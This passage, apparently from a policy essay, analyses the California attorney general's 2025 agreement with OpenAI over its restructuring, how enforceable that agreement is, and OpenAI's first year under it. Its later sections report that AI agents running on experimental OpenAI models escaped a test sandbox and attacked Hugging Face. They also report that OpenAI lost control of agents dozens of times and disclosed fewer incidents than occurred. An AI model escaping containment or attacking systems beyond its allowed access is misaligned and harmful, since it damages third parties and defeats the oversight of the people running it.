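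OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI.

Critics had two good answers to OpenAI's fundraising argument. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, said that a cap of 100 times the original investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but saw no reason to lift the caps for Microsoft and other existing investors. He also doubted that investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would demand refunds when the company was worth $500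 billion. Fundraising can explain why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares for new investors, but not why the charity had to give up its claim against earlier ones, unless they had the power to block the deal, as Microsoft did.

Lovely suggested an alternative that might have passed the legal test, in which OpenAI would have spun out its nonprofit as a fully independent body with $150 billion and the task of lobbying for binding safeguards on advanced AI. Neither Bonta nor OpenAI has published a comparison of the restructuring with options like that.

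Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen had wanted the nonprofit dissolved for much the same reason. If Weissman was right, Bonta bargained for the wrong thing, because control rights are worth little if a captive board never uses them, and only the money could have gone elsewhere.

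Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). "Hastily" is unfair to Jennings, who had opened her review more than a year earlier, and to Bonta, whose office had been questioning OpenAI since at least December 2024. However, only about two weeks passed between OpenAI's formal notice and the signing. Musk also had a competing AI company. When Bonta's office refused to join his suit in April 2025, it wrote that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Fidelity.

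The last step, that Bonta should therefore have sued, is the weakest. Lovely noted that the judge in Musk's case thought she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing (the legal right to bring the claim), and that the attorneys general had the power to sue but did not use it. But an attorney general who can sue is not obliged to do so when he can get much of what he wants by agreement.

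### The argument for settling

Bonta would have faced real risks in court. In its letter of May 15, OpenAI set aside its arguments about the limits of his authority and about whether California or Delaware law applied, saying they were unhelpful while the two sides were cooperating. It would surely have raised them in a lawsuit. By October OpenAI had also dropped the plan that critics had the strongest case against, which would have ended the nonprofit's control entirely. The remaining dispute was about whether weaker control and a 26 percent stake harmed the mission, and both sides could have hired experts to argue over that for years. Jennings had decided not to object, so Bonta would have been asking a judge to stop a deal that Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had accepted.

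Even if Bonta had won in court, he might not have got the terms he negotiated. A court could have blocked the restructuring and left the 2019 structure in place, with a board that had tried and failed to remove Altman. A judge would have been much less likely to design the new safety rules, order OpenAI's executives to meet Bonta's staff every quarter, or make the nonprofit pay for the state's experts in reviews of major changes. Even Mowshowitz thought the terms on control were "about as good as one can hope for" once OpenAI became a PBC, and that if they lasted they would matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits.

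This is a strong defense of settling, but it doesn't show that Bonta settled for enough. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Delay would have hurt OpenAI far more than the state. Without filing a lawsuit, Bonta could have used the deadline to press for a larger stake, published warrant terms, or keeping the caps on existing investors. The talks were private, so he may have tried and failed. The criticism that he could have pressed for more is more persuasive than the claim that he had to go to court.

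Nonprofit law scholars have given Bonta's approach some support, mostly from before the agreement. In a February 2024 paper, which the coalition's petition quotes, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote that OpenAI had "painstakingly structured" its 2019 reorganization to protect its status as a charity. The petition explained that the reorganization was permissible because the nonprofit had control, and Bonta and Jennings concentrated on that control. Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, saw "something to celebrate" in OpenAI's reversal but wanted details on how the nonprofit would actually be in control, she said in a May 6, 2025 interview, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*

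After the restructuring, Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explained why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. Some commentators had speculated that it had become a private foundation, a type of charity that faces stricter federal rules, including limits on how much of a business it may own. Her answer matters for a foundation whose wealth is nearly all in one company, but it doesn't settle whether a 26 percent stake was enough.

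### Lobbying and the threat to leave

Some critics thought Bonta had given way to political pressure. He approved the restructuring "after a heavy lobbying campaign" by OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). Lovely argued that the decision was more political than legal, because two elected officials were facing a company with up to $1.5 trillion in recent deals and lobbyists with deep ties to California politics.

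OpenAI also courted the nonprofits that opposed it. Six days after the coalition filed its petition, the company announced a commission to advise on its charitable work. The members included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment, a foundation that had signed the petition. OpenAI told Bonta that its outreach had included every petitioner. The company had good reason to consult such people because its charity had billions of dollars to give away, but it also had good reason to win them over because it needed the attorney general's consent.

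The more serious allegation was that OpenAI had threatened to leave the state. According to SFist (2025), The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that executives were considering leaving California while Bonta's office investigated. On October 28 Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". Lovely thought this contradicted the Journal's report. The two accounts can both be true, since executives may have discussed leaving before Altman ruled out the threat. But Bonta presumably knew about the report when Altman told him this, and Mowshowitz remarked that a company of OpenAI's size may not need to make such a threat explicitly.

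The agreement shows that the subject came up. Paragraph 1, which contains the headquarters promise, adds that OpenAI can now expand in California "as a result of this agreement". But the promise is subject to the mission and the directors' duties, so it would not stop the directors from moving OpenAI if they decided that the mission required it. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit would only have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to the move. No public document shows that Bonta accepted less money for the charity in order to keep OpenAI in California, but if he did, he got a weak promise in return.

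## Can the agreement be enforced, and has Bonta enforced it?

Paragraph 19 would give Bonta three weeks' notice of a move out of California, but he couldn't veto it. He would have to persuade OpenAI or a judge to stop it. Most of his powers under the agreement similarly let him get information and go to court, but OpenAI faces no set penalty if it breaks a promise. There is little public sign that he used these powers in the first year. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 under unfair competition and public nuisance law, which he could have done without the agreement.

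### What Bonta can demand

Paragraph 17 of the agreement, as published by the California Department of Justice, requires the PBC to publish an annual report. Paragraph 18 requires the PBC's senior staff to be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations".

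Paragraph 19 requires OpenAI to give 21 days' notice of four changes: a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, an amendment that weakens the Class N stock, or a headquarters move. Under paragraph 20, a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin.

The nonprofit pays for Bonta's experts only when they review one of these changes. If Bonta wanted a machine learning specialist to prepare his staff for a quarterly meeting about model testing, the state would have to pay. Before the restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that the mission needed an enforcer with "the resources and incentives to protect the public interest", either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. The agreement leaves enforcement to the attorneys general and adds few resources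 for routine oversight.

Under paragraph 24, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Under paragraph 27, neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so OpenAI can't end it alone when it goes public or when California elects a new attorney general. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a promise. But the agreement sets no fines, gives no deadline for fixing a breach, and appoints no outside monitor.

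Fines would have been awkward anyway. Only Bonta and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, though many of the promises concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, Bonta would probably have to sue the nonprofit for not making the PBC comply, and any fine would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

Bonta's strongest threat is to reopen the restructuring. His promise in paragraph 22 depends on OpenAI's account of the finances and on OpenAI having left out no facts material to his review. In paragraph 28 he says he is relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told him, and that he "reserves all rights and waives none". If OpenAI hid something important, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer binds him.

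The threat is limited because Bonta would have to show that the missing fact mattered to his review, and paragraph 22 does not specify what he could then ask for. Investors now hold shares in the PBC, and a court would be reluctant to undo their purchases, especially after a public listing. He could more realistically use a hidden fact to bargain for something smaller, such as more shares for the nonprofit or more independent directors.

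### The coalition's letters and the Musk verdict

EyesOnOpenAI tried to get Bonta to use this opening in the spring of 2026, when the trial in *Musk v. Altman* was making OpenAI's internal messages public. On May 6 the coalition wrote to him that the evidence showed OpenAI's leaders judging its structure by their personal gain. It also cited poor accounting for the nonprofit's assets and, based on texts between Altman and two Microsoft executives, questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. According to the Economic Security Project, Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" while seeking Bonta's consent.

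That claim would matter under paragraph 22, but the press release did not identify a fact that OpenAI had withheld. Evidence of selfish motives is not enough, because Bonta already knew in 2025 that OpenAI's executives and investors stood to gain from the restructuring.

A second letter, on May 26, concerned OpenAI's contract to buy computing hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever all held stakes. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called the contract self-dealing. The coalition asked Bonta to compel OpenAI to produce documents and to find out whether the company had kept details from his office.

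The letter raises a serious conflict of interest but is a weaker basis for reopening the restructuring. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the agreement, so it could have withheld the deal from Bonta only if talks were already under way. The stakes themselves might have been relevant earlier. The coalition also relied on a section of California's Corporations Code about self-dealing by nonprofit directors. It isn't obvious that the section applies, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and the buyer was presumably the business rather than the nonprofit.

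In the week before the second letter, the jury rejected Musk's case because he had waited too long to sue. The verdict removed the most prominent private challenge but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, leaving that question to the attorneys general.

By July the coalition was also appealing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Aguilar and Bracy urged the commission to delay OpenAI's stock market listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company disclosed the risks of its structure. They argued that one risk was that a court or regulator might make OpenAI transfer more equity to the nonprofit. They also reported that Bonta's office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI". The subject of that investigation is not public. It was probably separate from, or broader than, any inquiry into the hacking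 incident that Bonta later sued over, because OpenAI had disclosed that incident only the day before their article came out.

Aguilar and Bracy mentioned no reply from Bonta to the May letters, and none seems to have become public since. He also does not appear to have publicly defended the agreement's terms after autumn 2025.

### OpenAI's first year under the agreement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's 20 commitments against public information. The group found clear compliance with only five: the headquarters, the Class N stock, the mission, publication of the Charter, and the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance with eight more, largely because there was no public sign of a breach. Those eight include Bonta's regular meetings with OpenAI, and nothing about their frequency or content is public.

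The group listed three commitments as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the PBC's duty to support the nonprofit, and the independent majority on the PBC's board. On the second, it cited Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial, where he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, so his answer is weaker evidence than it sounds. But the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bonta may know much more, because the agreement entitles him to documents that outsiders cannot see.

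The PBC's first annual report could have supplied some of the missing information. Not For Private Gain wanted it to include the contract wording of the committee's approval right, an account of how directors handle their dual loyalties, and confirmation that the nonprofit's powers would continue after a stock market listing. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the report would naturally have been due by late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. Paragraph 17 requires a report "at least annually" but gives no date. OpenAI could argue that this means once per calendar year, but the report looks overdue.

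In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company's first year after the restructuring. The coalition evidently wrote it, since the report quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own. It argues that the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, and that OpenAI has not done so. The first claim is too broad, because the PBC's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security.

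The report card is fair about board overlap, except on timing. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on September 9 but not the PBC's, which met the requirement in paragraph 14 for a second nonprofit-only director. The report card describes this as "the last minute", although by its own count OpenAI had about six weeks left. It is right that the appointment was the minimum required. David Vélez and Robin Vince, appointed in July, joined both boards, so nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both.

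The writers also list business ties between OpenAI and its leaders, including the $20 billion Cerebras contract and the more than $2 billion that Altman holds in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI. None of these ties breaks the agreement by itself, because paragraph 16 requires policies on conflicts of interest but doesn't say what they must forbid. Altman's holdings don't affect the count of independent directors, because as an employee he can't be one. D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras matters more, because it gives the PBC's board another reason to doubt that he counts as independent.

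People who say OpenAI removed safety from its nonprofit's mission are confusing two documents. Fortune traced a change in the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, but paragraph 3 protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The wording of that mission is the same now as when Not For Private Gain quoted it in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so OpenAI did not break paragraph 3 by rewording its tax filings.

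Ebrahim, the Tufts professor, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. Paragraph 8 only partly addresses this concern, because directors can more easily justify a risky release when the mission doesn't mention safety.

The report card wrongly states that the agreement requires the nonprofit to "properly staff and resource" the Safety and Security Committee. No clause requires this, and the closest one, paragraph 13, puts the duty on the PBC. If the nonprofit's directors never ask for staff, the PBC has arguably not breached the agreement. Bonta would then have to argue that the directors had neglected their general duty of care, which is harder to prove than a breach of a specific promise.

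The writers also blame OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams "since" the restructuring, but then say this happened over roughly two years. OpenAI disbanded two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The agreement does not require the company to keep any particular team.

### The Hugging Face investigation and lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for about two and a half days. OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had raised the alarm.

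The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models. But paragraph 9 also covers safety practices in developing models, and Not For Private Gain considered the incident the most significant test yet of the new governance. It noted that OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests in late June and advised that stopping them "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. After the incident, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of its internal investigation.

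Other states acted publicly against OpenAI before Bonta did. Fifteen states demanded answers from the company on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may well be true, since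 he, unlike Iowa and Alabama, had a standing right to meet OpenAI's senior staff and could have used it without announcing anything.

On November 16 Bonta filed what appears to be the first suit by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

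Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing him. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Not For Private Gain's account partly supports him, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though the group thought OpenAI's case was arguably the most serious.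 But other labs' failures don't affect whether OpenAI misled the public or withheld information from investigators.

The caption of Bonta's suit cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. The complaint's introduction does not mention the agreement, and press accounts of the suit describe no claim based on it. The suit names the nonprofit as well as the PBC, but this is weak evidence that Bonta was enforcing charity law, because Florida also named the nonprofit when it sued in June, in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), and Florida had no such agreement.

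Bonta had practical reasons to choose these laws. They let him sue the PBC directly and ask a judge to order changes to its testing, take away profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total depends on how the judge counts violations. Each of the two defendants would owe about $200,000 if the judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million misled Californians. Paragraph 23 of the agreement preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so Bonta gave up no rights by suing this way.

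Even so, the obstruction charge overlaps with the agreement. OpenAI promised in paragraph 18 to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. If it concealed dozens of incidents from him, he could argue in the San Francisco court where he filed the suit that it broke that promise.

### Vigilance, or a failed agreement?

A more favorable view of Bonta is that the suit shows he meant his October 2025 promise to keep a close eye on OpenAI. He had an investigation open before the Hugging Face incident became public. He then sued a company whose presence in California he had celebrated a year earlier, apparently before any other state had sued over the incident. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight", which an attorney general captured by OpenAI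 would be unlikely to say.

The less flattering view is that Bonta needed to sue because the agreement had not worked. He promised in 2025 that OpenAI would prioritize safety, but he alleges in the complaint that it still puts growth first. If he proves this in court, he will also have largely proved that paragraph 8 failed to change OpenAI's behavior. He also had to subpoena information that he might have gotten in regular meetings, and he says even the subpoenas did not get it.

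Lévesque's wider comparison of AI companies, *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), supports this view. She examined Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures, and concluded that all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. If she is right, laws that apply to every company will protect the public better than special rules for one company's board. Her conclusion is somewhat too sweeping for OpenAI, whose safety committee has delayed models. Kolter testified that he had met no pushback when the committee used its authority.

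Both views can be true. The suit is good evidence that Bonta is willing to confront OpenAI, but weak evidence that he struck a good bargain, because the agreement played no visible part in it. A single incident can't show that the agreement is useless, and the committee may have prevented others that nobody has heard about. Bonta could easily show that he will enforce the agreement by asking OpenAI for the missing annual report, which would require no subpoenas or experts.
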